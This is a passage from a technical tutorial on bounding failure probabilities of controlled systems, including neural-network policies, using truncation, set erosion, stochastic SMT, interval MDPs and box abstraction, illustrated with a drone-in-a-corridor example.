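- Better training makes no difference. A useful check should at least require a longer or stronger series of disturbances to defeat a better policy.
- The disturbances react to the policy. A gust that reverses at exactly the moment the policy changes course is plausible for an opponent but not for the weather.
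- The counterexample fails when replayed in an accurate simulator. The remedy is then a more exact model. Probabilities would not help.
- A shield built from the analysis keeps interrupting a system that, on inspection, was in no danger.

A counterexample that needs only one or two ordinary disturbances, like TaxiNet's two wrong headings, points to the policy instead.

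## Can a worst-case proof be turned into a probability bound?

An UNSAT answer covers every sequence of disturbances that the query allows. An engineer can therefore leave improbable sequences out of the query and account for their probability separately. Let A be the set of sequences that the query still allows. If it is UNSAT, every sequence that causes a failure lies outside A, so

P(failure) ≤ P(the disturbances fall outside A)

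The inequality is sound because it treats every run outside A as a failure, but it is useful only if few harmless runs lie outside A, which is hard to achieve over long horizons. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures in long runs as an open problem because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

### Cutting off the noise

If the noise has no limit, the simplest choice of A is to cut the distribution off at some value b. The solver may then pick any disturbance between −b and b at each step. If the query is UNSAT for k steps, a failure requires at least one disturbance beyond b, and by the union bound

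P(failure within k steps) ≤ P(|w₁| > b) + … + P(|wₖ| > b)

The bound holds even if the disturbances are correlated. A normal variable lies more than 4 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.0000633. If the proof covers disturbances of up to 4 standard deviations over 100 steps, the failure probability is at most 100 × 0.0000633, or about 0.0063.

Suppose the drone's position is a real number and the gusts are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. A cut at 4 standard deviations limits gusts to 1, and such gusts never take the drone further than 1 from the centre line. The bound of 0.0063 therefore applies to flights of 100 steps. Since the walls are at 4, the proof can allow larger gusts, which improves the bound. Gusts of constant size b > 1 in one direction take the drone to k·b − (k − 1) after k steps, so the query for 100 steps stays UNSAT as long as b is below 1.03.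 This lowers the bound to 0.0038. For ten steps, b can be almost 1.3, or 5.2 standard deviations, and the bound drops to 0.000002. In more complicated systems, an engineer can use binary search to find the largest b that keeps the query UNSAT.

The method fails when the standard deviation is 0.5. The cut for 100 steps must still be below 1.03, which is now only 2.06 standard deviations, so the probabilities add up to 3.9, and a bound above 1 is useless. Yet an argument with exp(λx), like the one for accumulating disturbances, shows that the drone's probability of crashing within 100 steps in this wind is below one in 100 million. The bound is so much higher because it counts every gust stronger than 1.03 as a crash, while an average flight contains about four such gusts and nearly all of them are harmless.

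The result also depends on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. If an engineer knows the distribution's standard deviation but not its shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that a disturbance exceeds 4 standard deviations with probability at most 1/16, which also gives a worthless bound over 100 steps.

### Limiting the number of faults

For disturbances that are rare rather than large, A can limit how many occur, like the earlier limit on motor faults. If the query for the original corridor, with gusts of 2, allows at most two gusts, the drone gets no further than 3 from the centre. The answer is therefore UNSAT at every horizon, so a crash needs at least three gusts. With a gust probability of 0.1 at each step, the probability of three or more gusts in ten steps is 0.070.

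This bound is sound but 37 times the exact value of 0.00189, because three gusts are necessary for a crash but rarely sufficient. There are 120 ways to place three gusts in ten steps. The drone crashes only if the gusts come in consecutive steps, as they do in 8 of the 120 placements, and all blow in the same direction, which has probability 1/4. So only one in 60 flights with exactly three gusts ends in a crash.

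A more specific constraint gives a tighter bound. Tracing the possible crashes backwards from the wall shows that each one has at least three gusts in the same direction among its last four steps. The other step may be calm, as when two gusts take the drone to 3, a calm step returns it to 2, and two more gusts take it into the wall. The query is therefore still UNSAT if the constraint excludes only this pattern of gusts, and the union bound adds up the pattern's probability over every group of four successive steps.

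| Gusts that the query leaves out | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more in the whole flight | 0.070 | 0.998 |
| Three or more within four steps | 0.026 | 0.36 |
| Three or more in the same direction within four steps | 0.0067 | 0.093 |
| Exact crash probability, for comparison | 0.00189 | 0.023 |

A limit for the whole flight becomes useless as flights get longer, since almost every flight of 100 steps has at least three gusts. The limits for four steps stay useful on longer flights because their bounds grow in proportion to the horizon, roughly as the true probability does.

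Fault limits work best when faults are rare, and they require probabilities only for the faults. In the earlier example with mild gusts and motors that fail to respond to a command with probability 0.001, the drone cannot crash unless at least three faults occur, whatever the gusts do. If faults are independent, the probability of three or more in ten steps is 0.00000012. The probability of a crash in those steps is therefore no higher than this, even if the wind is adversarial, as long as the wind does not cause the faults.

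### Set erosion

Truncation still allows an adversary to push in the same direction at every step. *Set erosion* avoids this by removing the random noise from the worst-case query. The engineer shrinks the safe set by a margin, proves that the noise-free system stays within the smaller set, and separately shows that noise is unlikely to move the real system further than that margin from the noise-free one.

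In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues apply this to systems of the form

Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, dₜ) + wₜ

The function f describes the closed loop, including the policy. The noise wₜ is random and independent from step to step, while dₜ is a disturbance with known limits but no known distribution. The noise-free system is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, dₜ), with the same starting state and the same dₜ. In 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced the term *probabilistic tube* for the region around the noise-free run in which the noisy run probably stays. Its radii r₀, …, r_T must satisfy

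P(‖Xₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ rₜ for all t up to T) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose that, for every permitted starting state and every permitted sequence of dₜ, the ball of radius rₜ around xₜ lies inside the safe set at every step up to T. Then the noisy system stays in the safe set for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, with at least that probability, Xₜ is in the ball around xₜ at every step, and the ball contains only safe states.

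The analysis can therefore treat disturbances with unknown statistics as worst-case and the noise as random. The guarantee holds for every sequence of dₜ that does not depend on later noise, including sequences that depend on earlier noise.

The radius again depends on L. Here, one step of the noise-free system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, if dₜ is the same for both. For noise with variance σ² in n dimensions, the 2024 paper gives

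rₜ = √( σ² · (L²ᵗ − 1)/(L² − 1) · (ε₁·n + ε₂·ln(T/δ)) )

In one dimension, ε₁ = 2·ln 2 and ε₂ = 2. In higher dimensions, ε₁ = 2·ln(1 + 2/ε)/(1 − ε)² and ε₂ = 2/(1 − ε)² for any ε between 0 and 1. The formula also holds for some non-normal noise, including all bounded noise with mean zero, if a suitable constant replaces the variance. The T in the logarithm comes from a union bound over the steps.

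The simplest experiment by Liu and colleagues uses the system X' = 0.99X + w, which starts at 0 and has normal noise with variance 0.001. Without noise the system stays at 0, so only the size of the margin has to be determined. For 100 steps and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives a margin of 1.12. If the noise is instead truncated and an adversary chooses its value within the remaining range, the corresponding formula gives 10.8. The results of three million simulated runs were close to the set-erosion bound of 1.12.

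A stricter requirement needs only a slightly larger margin, because the margin grows with the square root of ln(T/δ). In this example, reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the margin from 1.03 to 1.29, a factor of 1.25. Older margins based on Markov's inequality grow with 1/√δ, so they would increase by a factor of 32. This difference can determine whether the method works. In an experiment from the 2025 paper, a controller had to keep three blocks joined by springs at minimum distances and below a speed limit. With the older margin, it had no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the new one, it worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the constraints.

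The 2025 paper also removes the T from the logarithm with a martingale argument that covers all steps at once. This helps if L is 1 or more. If L is below 1, the tube can be far too wide early in a long run, so Liu and colleagues divide the run into blocks and apply a union bound over them. In their discrete-time examples, single-step blocks were often nearly the best choice.

A more realistic experiment in the 2024 paper combines both kinds of disturbance. A simulated vehicle steers around three obstacles with random noise on its position and heading, while an adversary may change its turning rate by up to 0.1. The program FOSSIL proved that the noise-free vehicle stays in the eroded safe set, so the noisy vehicle avoids the obstacles with probability at least 0.9999. This bound assumes that the values of L, which Liu and colleagues estimated with a separate method, are correct. None of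 20,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle, but these runs alone would only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision probability is below 0.00015.

None of these experiments uses a learned policy. If a learned policy switches abruptly between discrete actions, no finite L exists, and even a finite L may leave out what makes the policy safe. The corridor policy moves the drone by a fixed distance of one unit, so two drones on the same side, both more than 1 from the centre, stay equally far apart. L is therefore 1, as it would be if the policy corrected nothing. Over 100 steps of normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 0.25, even the martingale version of set erosion can only bound the crash probability at 0.56. Truncation gave a bound of 0.0038 because the solver query contained the actual policy. Liu and colleagues found that worst-case bounds were always looser, but their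 comparison does not cover this case because it calculates the worst case from L alone.

### Solvers that compute with probabilities

Instead of adding probabilities after the query, one can include them in it. *Stochastic SMT*, which Fränzle, Hermanns and Teige introduced in 2008, extends ordinary SMT formulas with *randomised quantifiers*. An ordinary query asks whether there exist gusts g₁, g₂ and g₃ that cause a crash. A randomised quantifier gives a variable such as g₁ a distribution, and the answer is then a probability. The solver evaluates the formula from the inside out:

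- Once every quantified variable has a value, the result is 1 if the remaining constraints are satisfiable and 0 if they are not.
- For a variable with an ordinary "there exists", the result is the highest result among its possible values.
- For a random variable, it is the average over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

If all three gusts of the original corridor are random, the result is 0.00025, the exact crash probability for three steps. If a gust instead occurs with probability 0.1 at each step but an adversary chooses its direction, the adversary always picks the same direction and the result is 0.1³ = 0.001, four times as high. The adversary can react to the value of a random variable only if its own variable comes later in the order of quantifiers. If all its variables come last, its choices can depend on the entire future, like those of the solver in an ordinary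 query.

Storm computes the same maxima and averages for an MDP, but stochastic SMT does not need a list of all states, so positions and speeds can be real numbers. The disadvantage is that three possible gusts at each of 100 steps give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. A solver can skip many of them, for example when the remaining constraints are already unsatisfiable, but a model checker needs only nine states for the corridor because it merges all flights that reach the same position.

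Gao writes in *Verification of Stochastic Systems by Stochastic Satisfiability Modulo Theories with Continuous Domain* (2015) that a major limitation of the original approach is that its quantified variables can take only finitely many values. Normally distributed noise therefore has to be rounded first. Gao extends the method to continuous variables. *SReach* (2014) instead combines bounded SMT queries with statistical tests. The solver handles the real-valued dynamics and sampling handles the random quantities, so the result is an estimate with a stated confidence, as in statistical model checking. These methods were developed for *hybrid systems*, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, not for neural networks.

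### Why counting failures is harder than finding one

For neural networks, most work on exact probabilities concerns a single decision. Computing the violation rate of a region exactly means counting every violating input, while an ordinary query can stop at the first. (A computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so the inputs can be counted.)

Finding a violation is NP-complete, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* shows that counting violations is #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. It uses a known method to translate any 3-SAT formula into a network and a property, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A program that counts violating inputs could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT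 formula, and counting those solutions is known to be #P-complete.

Counting the inputs that violate a property is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, because the count answers that question too. It is probably much harder. A single violating input is enough to prove that the network can fail, but there is no comparably short proof that exactly 8,951 of 10,201 inputs fail. For some logical problems, such as 2-SAT, finding a solution is easy but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

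The difference is noticeable even for tiny networks. With two hidden layers of 32 neurons, an exact count took more than three hours for two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours for five. CountingProVe, a randomised algorithm from the same paper, needed about two hours for five inputs. It repeatedly splits the region so that each part contains about half of a sample of violating inputs, and keeps one part at random. After s splits, it counts the violations in the small remaining region and multiplies the count by 2ˢ.

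A single estimate of the number of violations may be far off, but it is correct on average. CountingProVe divides each estimate by a safety factor of 2^β. By Markov's inequality, the divided estimate exceeds the true number with probability at most 2^−β. The algorithm takes the lowest of t independent results, which is too high with probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this probability is below 1%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violations. For one of the networks with five inputs, the bounds on the violation rate were 48.6% and 52.2%.

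### Bounding the probability for one decision

Random inputs are rarely uniform, and the usual model of sensor noise is a normal distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds for this case. They divide the input space into boxes, which they call *probabilistic hulls*, and use CROWN, a program that bounds a network's outputs, to find boxes in which every input is safe or every input is unsafe. Then

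sum of P(safe boxes) ≤ P(safe decision) ≤ 1 − sum of P(unsafe boxes)

The boxes overlap at most along their edges, so their probabilities can be added. For normal noise with independent components, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which are easy to compute. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

It is difficult to choose boxes that are both large and either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. At each step, the method takes the undecided box with the highest probability. It samples inputs in this box, preferring those whose outputs are close to the border between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree splits the box into smaller boxes that roughly follow the border, and CROWN checks each of these.

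Li and colleagues tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The gap between the bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar, an earlier tool. A simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours on any network.

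The improvement came entirely from the lower bounds on safety. ProbStar had the better upper bound in eight of the nine cases. If both tools are correct, their results can be combined. For network 1-6, Li and colleagues proved that a decision is safe with probability at least 0.9847, and ProbStar gave an upper bound of 0.9972. The chance of an unsafe decision is therefore between about 0.3% and 1.5%.

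More inputs make the problem harder. For rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, the gap was between 0.08 and 0.65. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability largely undetermined, although ProbStar's gap was even wider.

These bounds are also too coarse to be added up over a whole run. If the chance of any unsafe decision in 100 steps must be at most 0.01, the union bound requires the probability per decision to average at most 0.0001, which is 1/150 of the narrowest gap for ACAS Xu. Each bound also applies to only one input distribution, and in a closed loop the distribution changes from step to step.

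## What if the probabilities are uncertain or wrong?

The main objection to a computed failure probability is that it is only as accurate as the distribution used to compute it, and a more precise model checker does not improve that distribution. The drone's crash probability depends on the figure of 0.05 for each gust and on the assumption that gusts are independent. Someone has to estimate the figure from data, and the assumption may be false.

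### How errors spread

In the original corridor, the drone crashes within three steps with probability 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00025. If gusts are twice as frequent, with a total probability of 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, the crash probability is 2 × 0.1³ = 0.002. A crash takes three gusts, so doubling the probability of each gust multiplies the crash probability by 2³ = 8. Even if gusts are only 10% more frequent than the engineer thinks, the crash probability is about a third higher.

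Volk and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in their board game, where each face of the die has probability 1/6. When they let these probabilities vary by up to 1/36 in either direction, the best chance of winning can range from 0.43 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a fair die. An error of this size in the die's probabilities affects the chance of winning much more than the player's strategy does.

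Errors about dependence between steps can be worse. Suppose each gust is followed by another in the same direction with probability 0.5, and otherwise by a calm step. The probability of a crash within three steps is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, a hundred times the original. If a gust follows a calm step with probability 1/18, gusts still occur in 10% of all steps, so an engineer who only counts gusts will still estimate a probability of 0.05 for each direction. But the crash probability over ten steps rises from 0.0019 to 0.11.

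### Intervals in place of numbers

An *interval MDP* gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of an exact value. Any distribution within these bounds is admissible. Once a policy has fixed the actions, an imaginary adversary called *nature* chooses among the admissible distributions. Letting nature make failure as likely as possible gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and letting it make failure as unlikely as possible gives a lower bound.

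Interval MDPs are a special case of *robust MDPs*, in which the set of admissible distributions can have any shape. Suilen and colleagues describe two other common kinds of set. One contains every distribution that, taken as a whole, stays within a set distance of an estimate. The other is a short list of complete models, such as one for calm days and one for stormy days.

For a fixed policy and a horizon, the calculation is the earlier recursion with a maximum in front. If x is not a bad state,

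pₖ₊₁(x) = max Σ P(x') · pₖ(x'), where the maximum runs over all admissible distributions P in state x

This is *robust value iteration*. Finding the maximum is called the *inner problem*, and for intervals it takes only a sort. Suppose a gust in each direction has a probability between 0.03 and 0.08, and a calm step has one between 0.8 and 0.95. Take the drone at position 3 with three steps left. The next gust may lead to a crash, a calm step leads to position 2, and a gust toward the centre leads to position 0. With two steps left, the failure probabilities of these three outcomes are 1, 0.0064 and 0. Nature then proceeds as follows:

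1. It gives each outcome its lower bound: 0.03 for the crash, 0.8 for position 2 and 0.03 for position 0. This leaves 0.14 to distribute.
2. It raises the worst outcome, the crash, to its upper bound of 0.08, which leaves 0.09.
3. It adds the remaining 0.09 to the next worst outcome, position 2, which now has 0.89.

The new value is 0.08 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.0064 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.0857. With exact probabilities it was 0.05225. For a three-step flight from the centre line, the same procedure gives a crash probability between 0.000054 and 0.00102. The upper bound is 19 times the lower, although the bounds on a single gust differ by a factor of only 2.7.

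### A separate choice in every state

The recursion assumes that nature can choose a distribution in each state independently of its choices in other states. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, makes the problem tractable. For discounted rewards and convex sets of distributions, Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a policy as solvable in polynomial time with rectangularity and NP-hard in general without it.

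The drawback of rectangularity is that nature can combine distributions that no real environment would. Suppose the engineer knows that a gust comes with probability 0.1 per step, but not how gusts divide between left and right, so each direction has the interval from 0 to 0.1. The drone's cargo comes loose if a gust to the right is immediately followed by one to the left. At position 0 nature makes all gusts blow to the right, and at position 2 it makes them all blow to the left, so the cargo comes loose within two steps with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if a gust to the right has the same probability p at every position, the true value is p × (0.1 − p), which is at most 0.0025, a quarter of the bound computed under rectangularity.

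The bound of 0.00102 for the three-step crash is not conservative in this way, because the same wind, with probability 0.08 in each direction, is the worst at every position that matters. A bound is conservative in this way only when one unknown quantity helps in some states and harms in others.

A model may let nature choose new transition probabilities each time the system returns to a state, or require it to keep its first choice. With rectangular intervals, both versions give the same worst-case probability of ever reaching a bad state. They can differ on the probability of reaching one within a limited number of steps, because the worst choice may depend on how many steps are left.

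### Learning the intervals from data

Intervals usually come from counting. If an engineer observes a situation N times and sees a particular outcome n times, the *Clopper–Pearson interval* contains all the probabilities for which a count of n would not be surprisingly high or low. The engineer chooses the confidence level. At 95%, for example, at least 95% of intervals computed this way are guaranteed to contain the true probability.

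A model has many transitions, and the guarantee must hold for all of them together. The usual solution is another union bound, which divides the permitted error among the intervals. The drone model has two unknown probabilities, one for each gust direction, so 95% confidence overall requires 97.5% for each. The table assumes that gusts in each direction make up exactly 5% of the recorded steps.

| Recorded steps | Gusts in each direction | Interval for each direction | Crash probability for three steps |
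|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.014 to 0.123 | 0.000005 to 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.036 to 0.068 | 0.00009 to 0.00063 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.045 to 0.055 | 0.00018 to 0.00033 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0485 to 0.0516 | 0.00023 to 0.00027 |

Ten times as much data makes the intervals about three times narrower. Raising the confidence level widens them relatively little. By Hoeffding's inequality, dividing a 5% error probability among a million transitions makes each interval only about 2.2 times wider than allowing 5% for each transition.

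The greater difficulty is that each transition needs its own data. The table pools the gusts from all positions, which is valid only if the wind doesn't depend on where the drone is. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate the gust probabilities near the wall from only the steps the drone spends there, about 47 out of 10,000. If an outward gust occurs in two of those 47 steps, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0.005 to 0.145.

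Events that never occur in the data can also be likely enough to matter. After N observations without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/N. Suppose a stronger gust could throw the drone straight from the centre line into the wall, and none has occurred in 10,000 steps. Its probability may still be as high as 0.0003 per step, or about 0.0009 over three steps. That is more than three times the crash probability from ordinary gusts, so most of the upper bound on the crash probability would come from an event nobody has seen. Lowering the gust's upper bound to one in a million per step would take three million steps without such a gust.

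Many tools collect data in rounds. They sample, compute intervals, solve the interval MDP, and sample again if the resulting bounds are too wide. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out a statistical error in most published versions of this loop. Each round uses the full confidence level, as if it were the only round. But the loop stops when the intervals look good, and the guarantee for a single round doesn't account for stopping based on the results. The paper instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the series gets. This also makes better use of the data, and the paper's tool needed on average a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method required.

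### Using what the transitions have in common

Giving each transition its own interval wastes information if the same few unknown quantities determine many transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

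The method first learns an ordinary interval from l to u for each such expression. Every interval then gives a constraint on the reliabilities:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

The true reliabilities must satisfy all these constraints, which leaves a small region of possible values. A linear program finds the lowest and highest values of each expression within this region. The new intervals are never wider than the old ones and are often much narrower, because data from one position now help narrow the intervals at others.

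The rover benchmark has six unknown parameters, 191,868 states and about a million transitions. Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs and set the overall confidence at 99.9%. With separate intervals for each expression, they could only show that the best policy's probability of success was between 0 and 0.797. With the shared constraints and the same data, the range was 0.488 to 0.515, and the calculation took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gain was smaller elsewhere. In the smallest version of the Aircraft benchmark, the range narrowed from 0.67–0.814 to 0.719–0.767.

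This improvement depends on the equations being correct. The data can sometimes reveal a wrong equation, because the constraints may contradict one another and leave no possible values. If the equations are correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most 0.1%. But a wrong equation can also leave a small region of possible values in the wrong place, which makes the result precise but false.

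### A neural network in the loop

Cleaveland and colleagues tested learned intervals on a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. A neural network detects the obstacle in camera images, and the car brakes only after a detection. To measure how often the network detects the obstacle at each distance, they recorded 181,000 images in 500 approaches. They divided the distances into bins, computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin, and used PRISM to calculate the range of possible safety probabilities.

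In 500 further runs with the braking system active, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. When the model used the measured detection rates as exact probabilities, its range of safety probabilities did not include the true value for any bin width. When it used confidence intervals instead, the range included the true value only for narrow bins, because the detection rate changes with distance inside a wide bin. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widened each interval by an estimate of this change. The range then included the true value for every bin width, though it was very large for wide bins.

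The intervals are probably narrower than the data justify, because the Clopper–Pearson method treats the 181,000 images as independent. The images come from only 500 approaches, about 360 from each, and successive images show nearly the same scene. The widening may have made up for this here, but it might not elsewhere.

### From exact probabilities to the worst case

If both ends of every interval are equal, nature has no choice, and the interval model is the ordinary Markov chain. If every transition that T permits has the interval [0, 1], nature can give the worst successor probability 1. The highest average is then the highest value among the successors, and robust value iteration becomes the worst-case recursion for Vₖ. The result is 1 if the solver would answer SAT and 0 if it would answer UNSAT.

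The corridor example also covers the cases in between. If each gust direction can have a probability anywhere from 0 to u, and a calm step has the remaining probability, the highest crash probability over three steps is 2u³ for u up to 0.5 and u² for larger u. This gives 0.00025 at u = 0.05, 0.25 at u = 0.5 and 1 at u = 1.

One model can also contain intervals of different widths. In the earlier example with mild gusts of 1 and faulty motors, suppose the engineer knows the gust probabilities but has no idea how often the motors fail. The probability of a fault then gets the interval from 0 to 1. In the worst case the motors fail at every step, but the drone still crashes within four steps only if all four gusts blow in the same direction. The crash probability is therefore at most 2 × 0.05⁴ = 0.0000125, whereas a purely worst-case query would return only SAT.

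For properties without a horizon, it matters whether an interval includes zero. In the earlier example of a device that resends a message, suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 1. The message eventually arrives with probability 1, whatever nature chooses. If the lower bound is 0, nature can make every attempt fail. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *stable* if each of its intervals either excludes zero or consists only of zero. The paper proves that, in a stable model, questions about whether a property can hold with probability 0 or 1 have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP. In other models, nature can remove transitions, and the analysis becomes a game against nature.

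### What intervals still miss

Intervals cover errors in the probabilities of the outcomes that the model contains. An outcome that the modeller left out has probability zero in every admissible distribution, however wide the other intervals are. Data cannot fully solve this problem because, as Kueffner and colleagues explain, no finite sample can rule out an unseen transition with a tiny probability, and without a time limit such a transition can decide the result. If a coin has shown only tails, the probability that repeated tosses will eventually produce heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't.

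Methods assume either that the modeller knows all possible outcomes or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, about 3,000 observations are enough to see a given outcome at least once with 95% probability. When the horizon is limited, a simpler precaution is to add an "anything else" outcome that counts as a failure and has a probability of at most 3/N, where N is the number of observations.

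Dependence on hidden history is harder to notice. An interval model allows the distribution to change at every step and to depend on everything that has happened so far. It therefore covers correlated gusts as long as the probability of the next gust, given the whole past, stays within its interval. In the wind where gusts come in series, that probability is 0.5 after a gust, far outside the interval of 0.045 to 0.055 that 10,000 steps would suggest. More data would make this worse by narrowing the interval around 0.05. The statistics used to compute such intervals assume that the samples are independent. For example, *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) learns intervals from samples of noise with an unknown distribution, but assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the rest and always follows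 the same distribution.

If the state includes the direction of the last gust, the engineer can learn separate intervals for each case. To check whether this is necessary, the engineer can count how often a gust is followed by another in the same direction. Among 1,000 gusts, this should happen about 50 times if gusts are independent and about 500 times in the correlated wind. This approach only works for dependence that someone thinks to look for.

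Finally, the environment may change after deployment. Ten thousand steps recorded in one afternoon include many gusts but only one day's weather. Suilen and colleagues discuss models in which the transition probabilities depend on random conditions, and ask how likely a drone is to fly safely on a random day. The sample size is then the number of days. If the policy meets its requirement under the conditions of 299 randomly chosen days, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it will do so on at least 99% of days, provided that future days resemble those in the sample.

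The data give no evidence that the probabilities will stay the same after deployment, so the operator has to keep counting gusts and faults. If gusts become twice as frequent, 100 steps will contain about 20 instead of 10, which is enough to raise suspicion. If a motor fault with probability 0.001 becomes twice as frequent, it takes about 10,000 steps to see the same difference.

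## How can failure probabilities be bounded when the state space is continuous?

A model checker can list the nine whole-number positions of the corridor, but if positions are real numbers, there are infinitely many. The checker can still handle a single starting position, because with three possible gusts per step, a seven-step flight can reach at most 3,280 states, counting the start. But if the drone may start anywhere between 0 and 1, every start gives a different chain. If the gusts follow a continuous distribution, even one start has infinitely many successors.

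The two main methods for bounding failure probabilities in a continuous state space are abstraction and certificates. Abstraction groups the states into finitely many boxes and bounds the failure probability of each box. A *certificate* is a function on the states whose existence proves the bound.

### Boxes of states

Suppose the policy moves the drone one unit left if x is above 0.5, one unit right if x is below −0.5, and otherwise leaves it in place. On whole numbers this is the original policy. The gusts are the same as before. If all starting positions from 0 to 1 form one box, the policy does not treat them alike, so the box has two parts:

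| Part of the box | Action | Gust of −2 (0.05) | No gust (0.9) | Gust of +2 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Stay | −2 to −1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Left | −2.5 to −2 | −0.5 to 0 | 1.5 to 2 |

The abstraction does not specify which row applies, but the gusts keep their probabilities within each row. A model checker then computes the highest failure probability over all choices of row. The analysis therefore assumes the worst case only for the position inside the box.

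The proof that this probability is an upper bound for every state in the box works backwards from the horizon:

1. With no steps left, a box counts as failed if it contains any failure state, so its value is at least that of each state in it.
2. Suppose the bound holds with k steps left. With k + 1 steps left, a state x lies in one part of its box. The outcomes for that part have the same probabilities as the outcomes for x, and each true successor of x lies in the corresponding successor box.
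3. The average over the successor boxes is therefore at least the true average for x, and the maximum over all parts of the box is at least as high.

Over three steps, the bound for the box from 0 to 1 is 0.00025. Three gusts to the right take its lower part to between 4 and 4.5, which is always a crash. Three gusts to the left take it to between −4 and −3.5. This whole interval counts as a crash because it touches the wall, although only a drone that started at exactly 0 hits it. The same happens to the upper part at the opposite wall. The true probability is 0.000125 for every start except 0 and 1. If we cut the box into quarters, the two middle quarters get this exact value, and the outer two keep 0.00025.

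### MOSAIC

In 2020, Bacci and Parker automated this method in an algorithm called MOSAIC. Its inputs are a trained network that chooses among a few actions, a deterministic model of the physics, and the probabilities of actuator faults.

MOSAIC first finds the parts of a box in which the network always chooses the same action. For each action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere. It then uses *branch and bound*, computing an upper and a lower bound on this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never chooses the action there. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the test on both halves, down to a minimum size.

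These bounds are quick to compute because they do not represent each neuron exactly. If a neuron's weighted sum z may be anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its output y only has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The constraints allow every output the neuron can produce, along with some it cannot. Unlike the exact encoding in a solver query, they need no variables that must be 0 or 1.

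MOSAIC uses *interval arithmetic* for the physics, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a pole's angle θ and velocity v both lie between 0 and 1, and one step adds v to θ and leaves v unchanged. The new angle lies between 0 and 2, so the new box of possible states includes θ = 2, v = 0. The pole cannot reach this state, because a pole with zero velocity keeps its old angle, which is at most 1. The box includes the state because it does not record which angles belong to which velocities, and these errors can grow with every step.

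MOSAIC builds the MDP step by step from the initial boxes up to the horizon, stopping early wherever a box touches a failure state. PRISM then computes the highest failure probability for each initial box. If this bound is above the permitted level, MOSAIC splits the box and analyses the pieces again.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems: balancing a pendulum, described by its angle and velocity, and balancing a pole on a moving cart, described by four variables. The policies were networks with three layers of 64 neurons, and at each step the system carried out the chosen action twice with probability 0.2. For the pendulum, MOSAIC built about 160,000 abstract states for a horizon of 7 steps, and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. For the cart, it built up to about 75,000. The analyses took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart.

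The upper bound was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region. This is a worst-case proof that no pattern of repeated actions within 7 steps can cause a failure from there, and it would hold for any fault probability. A high bound elsewhere is harder to interpret, because it may come from a bad policy or from boxes that are too large, and MOSAIC computes no lower bounds to help distinguish the two.

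### Random policies

If a policy chooses its actions at random, the action probabilities change continuously with the state, so it is usually impossible to split boxes until the policy behaves identically throughout each one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP, in which each part of a box has a range of probabilities for each action.

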